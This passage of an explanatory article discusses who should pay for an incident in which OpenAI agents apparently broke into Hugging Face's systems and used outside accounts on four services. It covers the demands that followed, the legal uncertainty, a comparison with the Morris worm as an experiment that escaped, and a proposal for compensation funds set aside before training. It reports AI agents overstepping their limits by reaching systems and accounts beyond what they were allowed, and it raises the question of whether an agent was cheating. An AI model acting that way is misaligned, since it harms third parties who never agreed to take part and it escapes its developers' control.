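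The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' logs and commit $100 million of computing power to help the community build defences. In a notice updated through July 29, OpenAI (2026) said it had helped with the investigation and given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. It did not mention paying for the rebuilding. OpenAI also said that agents had used four outside accounts on four services, two of them only to read data, so people outside Hugging Face also had checks to make.

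The law doesn't yet settle who should pay. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery among unresolved questions. Schneier asks why the United States isn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experiment that also escaped. Intent is a difficulty because nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to enter Hugging Face's systems. For now, eWeek advises affected companies to document their labour and outside costs.

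Before training starts, a developer can set aside money for people its agents might harm and name someone who can approve payments. The people affected didn't agree to take part in the run, so they shouldn't have to wait for a court to decide whether the agent was cheating.
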